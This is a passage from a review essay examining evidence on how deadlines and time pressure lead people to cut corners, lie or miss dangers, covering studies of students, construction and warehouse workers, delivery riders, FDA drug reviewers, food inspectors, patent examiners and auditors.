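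The students then checked their own work with Scrabble dictionaries and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. The experimenters left the room, and students put their workbooks and reports in separate sealed boxes, so they had good reason to think nobody could catch them. But each student had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round, which allowed the experimenters to match each workbook to its report without identifying the student.

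Students with a target falsely claimed success in an average of 11 percent of the rounds in which they fell short, compared with 3 percent for students who were doing their best (one-sided p = 0.007). The figure was 13 percent for those who could earn money and 8 percent for those with only a target, so some students apparently lied just for the satisfaction of having met it. Targets did not significantly raise output; students with a target averaged about six valid words and the others 5.5 (p = 0.12).

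The link between targets and false claims was especially strong when students had just missed their target. Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted this because a small lie is easier to justify than a large one, and because a near miss is more painful to admit when success is easy to imagine. Honest mistakes are also most likely in near misses, since a student with nine words might not notice that one of them broke the rules. But such mistakes probably do not explain most of the difference, because the students had at least 25 minutes and a dictionary, and the workbooks for those with targets had nine numbered lines, which made counting easier.

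The experiment is often relevant to deadlines, although it did not test one. Every student had the same minute to make words, and nobody was in a hurry when reporting the results. The students cheated because they had missed a target, and a deadline is also a target. For instance, a mechanic who finishes ten minutes late might record that she finished on time, even though she is no longer in a hurry.

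Schweitzer and colleagues explain the cheating as a weighing of costs against benefits, including the psychological benefit of claiming success. This explanation resembles the time-risk trade. *Motivated to disengage* argues that the rewards of reaching a goal are only part of the explanation. It proposes that commitment to a goal also encourages moral disengagement, in which people find reasons why their usual standards do not apply. On that view, a demanding target would make lying seem less wrong as well as more rewarding.

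### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

Two of the experimenters, Ordóñez and Schweitzer, later argued with colleagues in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) that researchers had overstated the benefits of setting goals and neglected the harm. In their view, goals often cause harm because they are specific and challenging, which is also what makes them effective. They compared goal setting to a strong medicine, which managers should prescribe carefully and monitor for side effects.

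Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, answered with *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused their critics of relying on anecdotes. The critics repeated their claim in *Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* and called for research on the full range of goals' effects. Latham and Locke (2009) then discussed what should count as evidence against goal setting in *Science and Ethics*.

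By 1990, Locke and Latham had reviewed nearly 400 studies of goals, the vast majority of which concentrated on the benefits. Even hundreds of such studies cannot show that cheating is rare, because researchers who measure only output will not discover that people lied about it. Stories of companies whose sales targets led to fraud do not establish how common cheating is either, because, like accident reports, they leave out the cases that went well. The word-making experiment is better evidence. It shows that a target can cause some people to lie when lying is safe and easy, but not how often this happens at work.

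### Scarcity of time

In *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* (2012), Anuj Shah (not the James Shah who studied goal shielding), Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir proposed that people who are short of money or time focus on the shortage, so they deal with the immediate problem and neglect others, including any that their solution causes later.

In one of their experiments, students played a quiz game with either plenty of time or very little in each round. Some could borrow seconds from later rounds, but lost two later seconds for every one they borrowed. Students who were short of time borrowed more and scored worse than equally hurried students who could not borrow. Shortcuts often involve a similar trade. A mechanic who skips a check, for example, saves minutes now but may lose hours to a faulty repair. However, the students broke no rule by borrowing, and they hurt only their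 own scores.

The evidence for the wider theory is mixed. When Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated their own experiments with larger samples, they again found that scarcity led people to borrow too much, but they did not confirm an earlier result suggesting that it left people mentally tired. In 2021, Michael O'Donnell and colleagues published replications of 20 studies from the literature that followed the 2012 paper. Some original results held up strongly and others clearly failed.

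The failed replications are a good reason to distrust general claims that scarcity impairs thinking. They are weaker evidence about deadlines, because they mainly concerned how making people think about scarcity affects things as varied as pain sensitivity and materialism. The borrowing result is more relevant to deadlines and has better support.

### From goals to deadlines

Goal shielding can explain why a nurse skips a hand rub under a deadline only if the deadline makes her more committed to finishing, or anxious enough to suppress her other goals. Deadlines plausibly do this, but the experiments on goal shielding did not test it. The nearest evidence comes from *Suicide Prevention Measures at High-Risk Locations*, a 2025 paper that cites research suggesting that people suppress other goals more when they are anxious or under acute social stress. A deadline that matters to someone can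 cause such stress.

Freund and Tomasik (2021), in *Managing conflicting goals through prioritization*, studied competing goals under a time limit. They gave 185 adults in Zurich a sorting task and a word puzzle to do in the same 240 seconds, with a countdown on the screen, and told them to try to solve both. People who concentrated on one task felt more conflict between the two, although Freund and Tomasik had expected them to feel less, and they also felt worse. In a second group given milder instructions, concentrating on one task was not linked to feeling conflict.

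If the people who concentrated on one task had pushed the other out of mind, they should have felt less torn. Their discomfort suggests that at least some of them knowingly neglected a goal they still cared about, much like the anxious seminarians. But everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment cannot show how the limit affected them. Freund and Tomasik also measured how people divided their effort rather than how easily each goal came to mind.

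Researchers have tested more directly whether a demanding task makes people forget what they planned to do. McDaniel and Scullin (2010) describe an experiment in which people had to produce random digits on top of their main task. This made people with ordinary instructions forget a planned action more often, but it did not affect those who had formed a specific plan linking the action to a signal. A nurse might similarly plan, "When I touch the curtain, I will clean my hands." McDaniel and Scullin doubt, though, that such plans make the action completely automatic. Producing the digits also added work without shortening the time available.

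A direct test would vary the deadline and measure both memory and behaviour. Researchers could give nurses a simulated ward round with either a tight or a generous time limit, interrupt them to time how quickly they recognised words about infection, and record whether they cleaned their hands. If a tight limit slowed recognition, and the nurses who slowed most also skipped the most hand rubs, that would support goal shielding. If hurried nurses recognised the words as quickly as the others but still skipped more hand rubs, it would be more likely that they chose to skip them to save time.

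## Since 2006: schedule pressure in construction, warehouses and delivery riding

Many construction workers, warehouse workers and delivery riders are short of time every day, so researchers can study time pressure without creating it. But its effects are hard to separate from those of fatigue, low pay and bad management. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and injury records, though a few virtual-reality experiments have varied time pressure directly.

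### Late building projects in Singapore

For *Effects of Schedule Pressure on Construction Performance* (2006), Nepal, Park and Son surveyed managers, engineers and supervisors at 38 construction sites in Singapore, and received 102 replies to 194 questionnaires. Respondents chose one of four levels of schedule pressure. "Normal" meant that the project was on schedule, "high" that it was behind or that management had brought the deadline forward, and "very high" that it was far behind or had lost much of its time. Of the 93 who answered this question, 81 percent chose high or very high.

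Nepal and colleagues also proposed that schedule pressure can create more schedule pressure. Crews with less time for each task may finish sooner, but they may also work out of sequence, deliberately cut corners, or make mistakes because they start without all the information they need. They then have to redo the faulty work, which delays the project further and increases the pressure.

The survey gives this account only limited support. Respondents rated productivity, work rate and quality on their sites from 1 to 5. Ratings of productivity and work rate did not differ significantly between levels of pressure (p = 0.67 and p = 0.58). Quality averaged 3.64 under normal pressure and 3.15 under very high pressure, but the overall comparison (p = 0.084) was significant only at the 0.10 threshold that Nepal and colleagues used. They nevertheless describe a "definite downward trend" in all three.

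Of 72 respondents under high or very high pressure, 28 disagreed that workers cut corners as pressure increases, 22 agreed or strongly agreed, and 22 chose "slightly agree", the middle of a scale with no neutral option. More agreed or strongly agreed that pressure caused defects (48) and out-of-sequence work (47). Nepal and colleagues suggest that the disagreement about shortcuts may reflect the many foreign workers on Singapore's sites, whom other researchers describe as less willing to complain. Supervisors may also not see the shortcuts, or may not want to report their own crews.

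A survey like this can show what supervisors believe, but it is poor evidence that pressure lowers quality. A site that has to redo bad work will fall behind, and it would then count as a high-pressure site in the questionnaire even if the pressure did no harm.

Nepal and colleagues left safety out of their survey because they thought it was related to the other three outcomes. Even so, Pooladvand and Hasanzadeh (2022), in *Neurophysiological evaluation of workers' decision dynamics under time pressure*, cite the survey as evidence that workers cut corners on safety to meet schedules. They also cite more relevant research, which found that projects ahead of schedule reported few injuries and late projects reported more. This may be partly because badly managed projects are both late and dangerous, and because accidents cause delays.

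Han and colleagues tried to connect these factors in a computer simulation. They found that managing rework and schedule delays was critical to safety, according to ISHN's *Deadlines can erode safety and promote risk taking*. A simulation can show how such a cycle might develop, but its results depend on the links its builders assumed between the factors.

### Moving live power lines in virtual reality

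Pooladvand and Hasanzadeh measured brain activity and performance under time pressure in 33 civil engineering and construction students, who had worked in the industry for an average of 18 months. Each student stood in a real lift bucket, wearing insulating gloves, a fall-arrest harness and a virtual-reality headset. The student used a real hot stick (an insulated pole for handling live wires) to move three virtual power lines from an old pole to a new one and remove their insulating covers. Anyone who came too close to a line saw and heard an arc flash, an explosive electrical discharge.

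All the students first did the job at their own pace. They then did two hurried rounds, each with a limit ten seconds shorter than their first time. In one of these, they also did a memory task, listening to a series of numbers and saying "yes" whenever a number matched the one two places earlier. The experimenters balanced the order of the hurried rounds, so about half the students should have had the memory task in the earlier one. Students could earn a bonus in the hurried rounds by finishing on time and, when they had the memory task, answering it correctly.

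In *Effect of Time Pressure and Cognitive Demand on Line Workers' Risk-Taking Behaviors*, Pooladvand, Kiper and colleagues report the same students' eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress.

| | At rest | Own pace | Time limit | Time limit and memory task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 76.5 | 90.2 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
| Skin conductance (microsiemens) | 2.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
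| Fall in performance score from own pace | | | 13% | 42% |

These scores are weaker evidence of danger than they seem. The experimenters counted each student's arc flashes, then added one error for finishing late and, in the last condition, another for any mistake in the memory task. A student could score worse in the hurried rounds without going closer to the wires. A 13 percent fall amounts to at most about four extra errors among 33 people, and late finishes alone could account for them. Pooladvand and Hasanzadeh write that arc flashes became more common, but they report only the combined score, not a separate count of arc flashes.

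Apart from the time limit, the hurried rounds differed from the first because they offered a bonus and the students had already practised. Practice should have made the limit easier to meet, which would hide some of the effect of hurry, but it might also have made the students complacent. A better design would offer the same pay in every round, let some students start with a hurried round, and record how close each hand came to the wires.

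In interviews afterwards, students described the hurried rounds as risky, but they were worried about losing the bonus, not electrocution. Pooladvand and Hasanzadeh conclude that hurry made them focus on gains and overlook the danger. But the bonus was the only thing the students could really lose, so it was sensible to risk a simulated explosion to save time and earn real money. A line worker whose life is at stake might choose differently. Cancelling the bonus after an arc flash, much as Beck and colleagues cancelled students' pay after a near miss, would have given the students a reason to be careful.

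The eye-tracking results do not show that hurry narrowed attention. Pooladvand and colleagues found that students under the time limit looked longer at the power lines than at their surroundings, and took this as a sign of limited attention. But the students had to move the lines, and the paper gives no matching figures for the unhurried round. The lines received about 63 percent of the viewing time recorded in these two areas under the time limit alone, and 62 percent when students also had the memory task. If the extra load had narrowed their attention to the main task, this share should have risen.

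The experiment was also a poor test of attention narrowing because the wires were both the focus of the task and the main danger. Someone who attends only to the wires should be better at keeping a safe distance from them. A better test would use a hazard at the edge of the task, such as a colleague walking underneath, which a worker could overlook as a busy nurse overlooks the hand-rub dispenser.

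The physiological measures give some evidence that the time limit was stressful. Skin conductance was significantly higher than in the unhurried round, although it might also have risen because the students got warmer in their equipment. Heart rate did not differ significantly. A cap that used infrared light to estimate blood oxygen in five brain areas also detected no significant difference when only the time limit applied (the lowest p-value was 0.058). When the memory task was added, blood oxygen increased significantly in four of the five areas.

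Pooladvand and Hasanzadeh interpret the brain measurements as signs that students saw less risk. That goes well beyond the data, because more activity in areas used for planning and movement could mean that the task was harder. The memory-task results also cannot isolate the effect of hurry.

### Taking more risks with better protection

The electrical experiment was meant to test whether hurry worsens *risk compensation*, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. But all the students had the same protective equipment in every round, so the experiment could not show whether the equipment made them less careful. Testing whether hurry worsens risk compensation would require varying both the protection and the time limit.

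In one of the earlier roofing experiments, which varied the protection, students worked on a sloping roof section while virtual reality made it look like the top of a two-storey house. Roofing Contractor's *Roofers Take More Risks When Using Additional Safety Gear* reports that additional protection increased risk-taking by up to 55 percent, with students stepping closer to the edge, leaning over it and spending longer exposed to a fall.

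*Productivity-Safety Model* (Hasanzadeh and de la Garza, 2020) also examined whether safer conditions encourage roofers to work faster. If they do, workers might use some of the safety a guardrail adds to save time, as Rasmussen expected people to do with any extra margin. But the students in the study knew they could not fall two storeys, and the 55 percent figure describes risky behaviour, not injuries. A roofer who leans out twice as often behind a sound guardrail may still be much safer than one who works carefully without it.

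### Companies that just meet their earnings forecasts

Studies of injury records don't rely on simulated danger. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel (2017) used records from OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, to study companies under pressure from investors. A company's share price may fall if it misses analysts' earnings forecasts, so companies that exactly meet or barely beat a forecast are more likely than others to have strained to reach it.

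In years when companies met or barely beat their forecasts, about one worker in 24 had a recorded injury or illness, compared with one in 27 in other years. The rate was about 12 percent higher, or roughly five more cases a year per thousand workers.

Caskey and Ozel linked the higher rates to heavier workloads and to unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Only the heavier workloads resemble time pressure, because a company that cancels safety training or postpones maintenance can cause injuries without rushing its workers.

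The difference was larger where unions had less presence and where injury claims had less effect on a company's insurance premiums. This fits the reasoning behind the mechanic's skipped check, because a company that bears less of the cost of an accident has less reason to prevent it. Other explanations are possible. For example, a surge in orders could raise earnings just enough to meet the forecast while also increasing overtime and the number of inexperienced staff.

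OSHA's figures were annual, so they could not show whether injuries rose as the end of the financial year approached. Monthly records would be a better test. If injuries rose in the last weeks at companies close to their forecasts, but not at companies far above or below them, a deadline would be a more convincing explanation.

### The pace of work at Amazon

In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published an investigation of Amazon's warehouses. They concluded that it was nearly impossible to follow Amazon's safety procedures at the pace the company demanded. If so, the work had a time ratio above 1. They also calculated that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023.

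The most relevant evidence came from Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study that began in 2020. Early in the pandemic, Amazon had temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed its speed requirements. The Soteria team linked this change to fewer injuries and recommended keeping it, but Amazon did not. In response to the Senate report, Amazon said a second internal team had found Soteria's methods and conclusions wrong. It also accused the Senate investigators of using selective and outdated information, and said its recorded injury rate had fallen by more than a quarter since 2019.

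Amazon's relaxation of discipline during the pandemic was close to an experiment on how discipline affects injuries, but the pandemic also changed who was working, what customers ordered and how closely people worked together. Amazon could have separated these effects by restoring discipline at randomly chosen warehouses first and comparing them with the rest. The fall in injuries since 2019 does not show whether a fast pace causes injuries either, because better equipment could reduce injuries even while the pace continued to cause some.

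Injury rates also do not show how often workers broke rules. A worker who lifts and twists thousands of times in a shift can hurt her back while following every procedure, so a faster pace could cause more injuries without more shortcuts. To learn whether pace leads to rule-breaking, an observer would have to record whether workers follow specific procedures, such as waiting for help with heavy boxes.

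### Delivery riders and red lights

In China, food-delivery platforms set a time limit for each order, pay riders by the delivery and often penalise lateness. Xu, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, reviewed 47 sources and concluded that risky riding is partly a response to these conditions. They describe a Hangzhou survey that found riders might take risks even when they thought a crash was likely, largely because of income pressure and strict time limits. Those riders recognised the danger, so they more likely accepted it to save time than missed it because time pressure had narrowed their attention.

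Delivery riders often blame time pressure for their rule-breaking. *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, a text-mining study, found that running red lights was one of the most prominent topics in what riders said about their work. Many said they would stop breaking traffic rules if they had enough time. These statements are useful evidence of their reasons, but riders also have an interest in blaming the app, and a rider given more time might use it to fit in another order.

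Wearing a helmet takes almost no time, so helmet use is a rough test of whether riders are only saving time or have come to care less about safety. *Delivery workers' subordinate work in delivery platform companies and street accidents* links running red lights to time pressure, but 88 percent of the delivery workers in the study wore helmets, and many kept them on while collecting and handing over goods. In *A decision tree model for traffic accident prediction among food delivery riders*, a study in Thailand, every rider reported wearing a helmet, although 45.1 percent had been in traffic accidents.

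These figures suggest that riders follow a rule that takes no extra time while breaking others that slow them down. But the figures do not show whether the same riders are less likely to wear helmets when they are in a hurry, and riders may wear them partly because the police can easily spot a bare head. Researchers could compare how often riders signal turns at busy and quiet times of day, because signalling would not slow them down either.

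Crash figures are harder to attribute to deadlines. *Work-related musculoskeletal disorders among gig-based food delivery workers*, a meta-analysis, estimated that 25 percent of delivery workers had been in road accidents, but the studies it pooled differed so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular group. Xu and colleagues cite a survey in Guangzhou in which riders worked a median of 63 hours a week and 40.8 percent had cumulative fatigue. In the Thai study, the main predictors of accidents were job stress, fatigue, sleep, riding in the rain and modified motorcycles.

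A tired rider checking her phone for the next order may also run a red light without meaning to. Most of the studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed measured everything at one point in time, and many relied on riders' own reports, so it is hard to tell such errors from deliberate shortcuts in their data.

### Giving riders more time

Chinese delivery platforms have changed their time limits in ways that could help. In 2020, Sixth Tone, a Chinese news outlet, reported that Ele.me would let customers give riders five or ten extra minutes and would stop punishing couriers with good records for late deliveries. Hours later, its competitor Meituan promised to add an eight-minute buffer.

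According to Sixth Tone, Meituan later changed its app to record how long each rider waits at red lights, using live traffic-light data, and extend the delivery limit by that amount. Running a red light therefore no longer helps a rider avoid being late, but it still lets her finish sooner and start another paid delivery.

This could help researchers separate the effect of the deadline from that of pay per delivery. If Meituan introduced the feature in some cities before others, researchers could compare how often riders ran red lights in cities with and without it. A large drop would suggest the deadline had been the main cause, while little change would point towards pay or habit. However, the app also tells riders to stop and notifies them that it is recording their wait, so some might obey because of the reminder or because they feel watched.

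Xu and colleagues list the shortage of intervention studies among the main gaps in the research, and platforms' announcements do not fill it. Australian researchers and officials have paid more attention to road safety messages. The New South Wales safety regulator received one report of an incident involving a delivery worker in 2017 and 19 in the first half of 2020, according to the Department of Customer Service's *Road safety messaging trial with food delivery workers report*. More riders or better reporting could explain part of that increase.

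*Work health and safety of food delivery workers in the gig economy*, the registration of a randomised trial at two sites, describes a test of messages about delivery windows. The researchers also planned to ask riders whether they believed that exceeding the app's estimated delivery time would harm their performance scores. Correcting riders who overestimate the penalty for lateness might make them hurry less, even with the same time limit, but it would not help riders who are right about the penalty.

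Governments could also penalise delivery platforms, instead of riders, for dangerous riding. *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries* presents an economic model in which penalising only the platform produces the greatest total benefit to society, as long as the penalty is not too high. Fining a rider for running a red light does not change her deadline, but a platform that has to pay for violations can lengthen it. In the model, lower penalties for riders also make them more willing to accept long or badly paid deliveries, so the platform can serve a larger area.

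## Since 2008: drug reviewers, inspectors and auditors working to deadlines

When a law or timetable sets a deadline, careful and careless people face the same date, so researchers can more easily separate the effect of hurry from that of character. Officials who approve medicines, inspect kitchens or grant patents work to such deadlines, as do auditors, who check companies' accounts. Their work requires judgement, so hurry can make them less thorough without leading them to break a rule.

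### The deadline for approving a medicine

Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no effective deadline for deciding whether a new medicine could go on sale. That year Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, and the agency promised faster decisions in return. It aimed to review nine out of ten applications within 6 months for "priority" drugs, which were expected to be significantly better than existing treatments, and within 12 months for standard ones. In 1997 the limit for standard drugs fell to 10 months.

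No law required the FDA to meet these deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). But the agency could have lost tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff if it missed them, as Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Once a drug's review had missed its deadline, finishing it quickly could no longer help the agency reach its target, so reviewers had less reason to hurry.

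These incentives should produce a rush of approvals just before the deadline and fewer just after it. To check, Carpenter and colleagues studied drugs that were eventually approved, estimating how likely the FDA was to approve each one in a given month if it had not already done so. The table shows their estimates for standard drugs, relative to a common baseline.

| | Month 10 | Month 12 | Month 14 |
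|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deadlines | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 12-month deadline | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| 10-month deadline | 7.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did, which is good evidence that the deadline affected when the FDA made its decisions. But the fall between months 10 and 12 under the newer deadline was not statistically significant. For priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in month 6, the month of the deadline, as in month 4.

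### Were the last-minute approvals less safe?

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs approved in the two months before their FDA review deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the agency's most serious kind (1.2 to 20.5). The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The intervals are wide because few drugs had either problem.

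The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said that the agency's own records had "missed a whole bunch". According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (2008), the corrected data showed severe safety problems with 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others, up from 14 and 3 percent in the original study. The correction lowers the odds ratio implied by these percentages from about 5 to about 3.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1.5 to 8, so the link is weaker but still present.

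The 2012 paper analysed 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease each one treated, its priority status, the number of existing drugs for that disease and the company's experience. The odds ratio was 3.27 for black-box warnings and 6.92 for safety withdrawals. Based on the published standard errors, plausible values range from about 1.2 to 9 for warnings and from 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

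The agency chose which drugs to approve close to a deadline, even though it did not choose the deadlines drug by drug. Reviewers may approve the easy cases early and spend all the available time on the doubtful ones, which might turn out more dangerous however long the review took. Carpenter and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching drugs with similar recorded characteristics. They also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that had taken about as long to review before deadlines existed, and report that the result held. This second check is more persuasive, because drugs that take equally long to review should be similarly difficult. But the reviewing centre's staff more than doubled between 1981 and 2005, so a 12-month review in 1985 may have involved an easier drug than a 12-month review in 1995.

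By contrast, FDA staff later found that how close to its deadline the agency had approved a drug did not predict safety withdrawals or new boxed warnings (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials*). Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal database of 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 onwards and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 of the drugs had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. Co-author Clark Nardinelli had also written the agency's 2008 reply to Carpenter.

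This is a serious challenge, since the agency should know its own dates best and the drugs' dangers had more time to emerge. But 11 withdrawals are too few to rule out a fairly large effect. The study also left out drugs submitted under the original 12-month deadline, so both results could be right if the FDA had learned to work faster without losing quality. Schick and colleagues go too far when they suggest that reviewers could not have foreseen the later problems. They tested only information that is easy to quantify, and a reviewer with another month might have noticed something harder to measure.

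### Clearing the desk in December

The end of the year has nothing to do with how difficult a drug is to assess, so comparing December with other months can help show the effect of deadlines. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 15 percent of American approvals came in December, almost twice the average for the other months. In their data from Europe and Asia, December's share was 21 percent. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in Asia.

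None of these dates was an official deadline. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a formal quota would have produced a rush then. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials want to finish pending work before a new period begins. Their evidence is that the December rush was larger in years when the agency had approved few drugs before December.

Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of harm, including hospital stays and deaths, than other drugs for the same diseases. Drugs approved in December were no more chemically novel than the rest, and companies did not seem to time their applications for a December decision. But reports of harm are a rough measure of safety, because a drug with more users attracts more reports. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They cannot account for the lives saved when patients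 receive a good drug sooner, so the figure does not show that slower reviews would be better overall.

The FDA decides a drug's dose, permitted uses and label warnings as well as whether to approve it, so a rushed review can lead to mistakes even when approval is justified. The label is usually settled last, and in a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, staff complained of a rush to finish labels at the end of a review. A late decision is visible immediately, while a missing warning may take years to cause problems that anyone can trace to it.

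The FDA recently tried much shorter reviews under a voucher programme, aiming to decide on selected drugs within one to two months. RAPS's *DIA*, a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, quotes Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, as calling this almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". By November 2026 the FDA appeared to have paused the programme (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). It will take years to learn whether these drugs have more safety problems than others, and a fair comparison will be hard because officials picked them for special treatment.

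### Kitchen inspections that threaten to run late

Food inspectors have no legal deadline for each visit, but most want to finish at their usual time. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, used American inspection records to study how an inspector's day affects the number of violations she reports. Their data include 5,328 visits that were the inspector's first of the day and 3,618 that were her second.

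Inspectors recorded about 3 to 4 percent fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, or roughly 12 to 15 percent fewer after four hours. They also recorded about 5 percent fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time.

Inspectors usually become more tired and more eager to go home as the day goes on, but differences in their schedules can separate the two effects. Suppose two inspectors who normally finish at half past four each start an hour-long visit at four, one after inspecting kitchens all day and the other after a day at her desk. They have the same reason to hurry, but the first has done more inspecting. Now suppose two inspectors have each inspected for five hours, and one begins her last visit at one o'clock and the other at four. Only the second risks finishing late. With enough visits like these, Ibanez and Toffel could estimate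 each effect while holding the other constant.

The separation isn't perfect, because desk work is tiring too, and a kitchen may be in a different state at four o'clock than at one. The inspectors' strictness also varied for reasons unrelated to time. They recorded more violations after visiting a place with a poor record, perhaps because the violations there made them more suspicious or reminded them what to look for. They were therefore probably missing some violations, or letting them pass, on other days.

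According to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018), better schedules could uncover hundreds of thousands of overlooked violations a year and prevent 19 million illnesses. The first estimate is closer to the evidence, because inspection records contain what inspectors wrote down and don't track how many customers fell ill.

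### Patent examiners who lose time when promoted

American patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. The patent office presumes that an application meets the legal requirements, so an examiner who wants to reject it has to find a reason, such as an earlier invention that was much the same. If she runs out of time before finding a reason, she is likely to grant the patent.

Each promotion cuts the time the patent office allows an examiner to review an application by about 10 to 15 percent, and examiners in the top grade get roughly half as long as those in the bottom grade. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) found that examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them after promotion. Because the study followed the same examiners through successive promotions,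 lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners cannot explain the results.

In data on 1.4 million applications, examiners in a senior grade granted patents at a rate 29 percent higher than those in a junior one, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019). Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling every examiner's time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

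Promotion changes more than the time allowed. Senior examiners also have more experience, and some can grant patents without a supervisor's approval. Their higher grant rate could also mean they reject fewer good applications by mistake. But Frakes and Wasserman found signs that the extra patents were weaker than average, which supports their explanation that examiners had too little time to find flaws.

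### Auditors and steps nobody performed

In 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began cutting the time that larger companies had to file their annual reports, from 90 days after the end of the financial year to 75, and later to 60 for the largest. Auditors must finish before a company files, so they lost time too. Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, found that the quality of reported earnings fell where the new deadlines left less time for the audit. Low-quality earnings depend heavily on managers' estimates and are a poor guide to how the business is doing.

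Smaller companies kept the old deadline, which makes the comparison stronger. But the companies with the new deadline also had less time to prepare their accounts, so their auditors may have received worse figures. New American rules on companies' financial controls took effect soon afterwards and also gave auditors of larger companies more work.

Researchers have also surveyed auditors, because poor accounts do not show what the auditors did differently. Auditors work through a list of procedures and sign each one when they finish it. *Premature sign-off* means signing for a step without doing the work. In a survey for an American commission on auditors' responsibilities, published in 1978, more than half of the respondents said they had done this at least once without covering the step in another way or noting that they had left it out. In 2003, Coram, Ng and Woodliff reported that 63 percent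 of the Australian auditors they surveyed had sometimes done something that lowered the quality of an audit, a broader category that includes accepting a client's weak explanation.

These surveys probably understate the problem, since few people gain by admitting to a false signature. They are weaker evidence about its cause, because auditors often blame tight time budgets but may also skip steps they think are pointless. Like the software developers who hid their shortcuts, auditors can expect their managers to notice a missed budget at once, but a skipped step only if something goes wrong.

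### Broken rules and hasty judgements

| Case | Did anyone break a rule? | Which explanation fits? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug reviewers | The studies do not show that anyone did | They missed a danger, or accepted more risk to be on time |
| Food inspectors | Yes, if they saw a violation and left it out | They looked less carefully, or saved the time it takes to record a violation |
| Patent examiners | Usually not | They did not find the flaw because they stopped searching |
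| Auditors who signed for undone work | Yes | They traded the rule for time |

Premature sign-off is the clearest violation of the four, because an auditor who signs for work she has not done almost certainly knows it. The patent examiner's case is the least like a violation. She knows the rule and applies it to what she has found, but she has not had time to find enough. This can happen without any narrowing of attention, because even a calm examiner cannot weigh an earlier invention she has not found.

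The third explanation, that hurry changes what people want, is not necessary to account for any of these studies' results. An inspector whose last visit starts late may be no more eager to get home than she was the day before, but a thorough inspection would take up more of her evening.

Drug reviewers are the hardest group to classify as either knowingly accepting risks or missing them, but the FDA's files could help. Researchers could read what reviewers wrote before approval about drugs that later proved dangerous. If a reviewer had raised the danger and the agency approved the drug on schedule without a warning, it probably accepted the risk to meet the deadline, but if nobody had mentioned the danger, the reviewers probably missed it. To learn whether they missed it because they were hurrying, researchers would have to check whether reviewers missed fewer such dangers when the deadline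 was further away.

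## 2012 to 2024: tests of whether hurry makes people reckless or dishonest

Tests of whether hurry makes people reckless or dishonest work better when the bad choice takes about as long as the alternative. Examples are taking the riskier of two gambles, lying about a die roll and withholding money from a group. An auditor who signs for a step she never did saves time, so her false signature does not show that hurry changed what she wanted.

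### Faster, narrower and simpler choices

One of the earliest of these experiments found that hurry made people more careful. Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981), in *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior*, asked 36 people to choose between pairs of gambles, with 8, 16 or 32 seconds for each choice. Both gambles in a pair had the same average payout, but one was riskier. People took fewer risks with 8 seconds than with 16 or 32. They also spent more of their time looking at how much they could lose and how likely they were to lose it. With 32 seconds, they preferred to look at what they could win.

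The caution may therefore have come from what people read. Someone who has time for only half the information, and reads the half about losses, will choose cautiously even if her attitude to risk hasn't changed. Narrowed attention would usually make a hurried worker miss a danger, but here the danger was part of the task.

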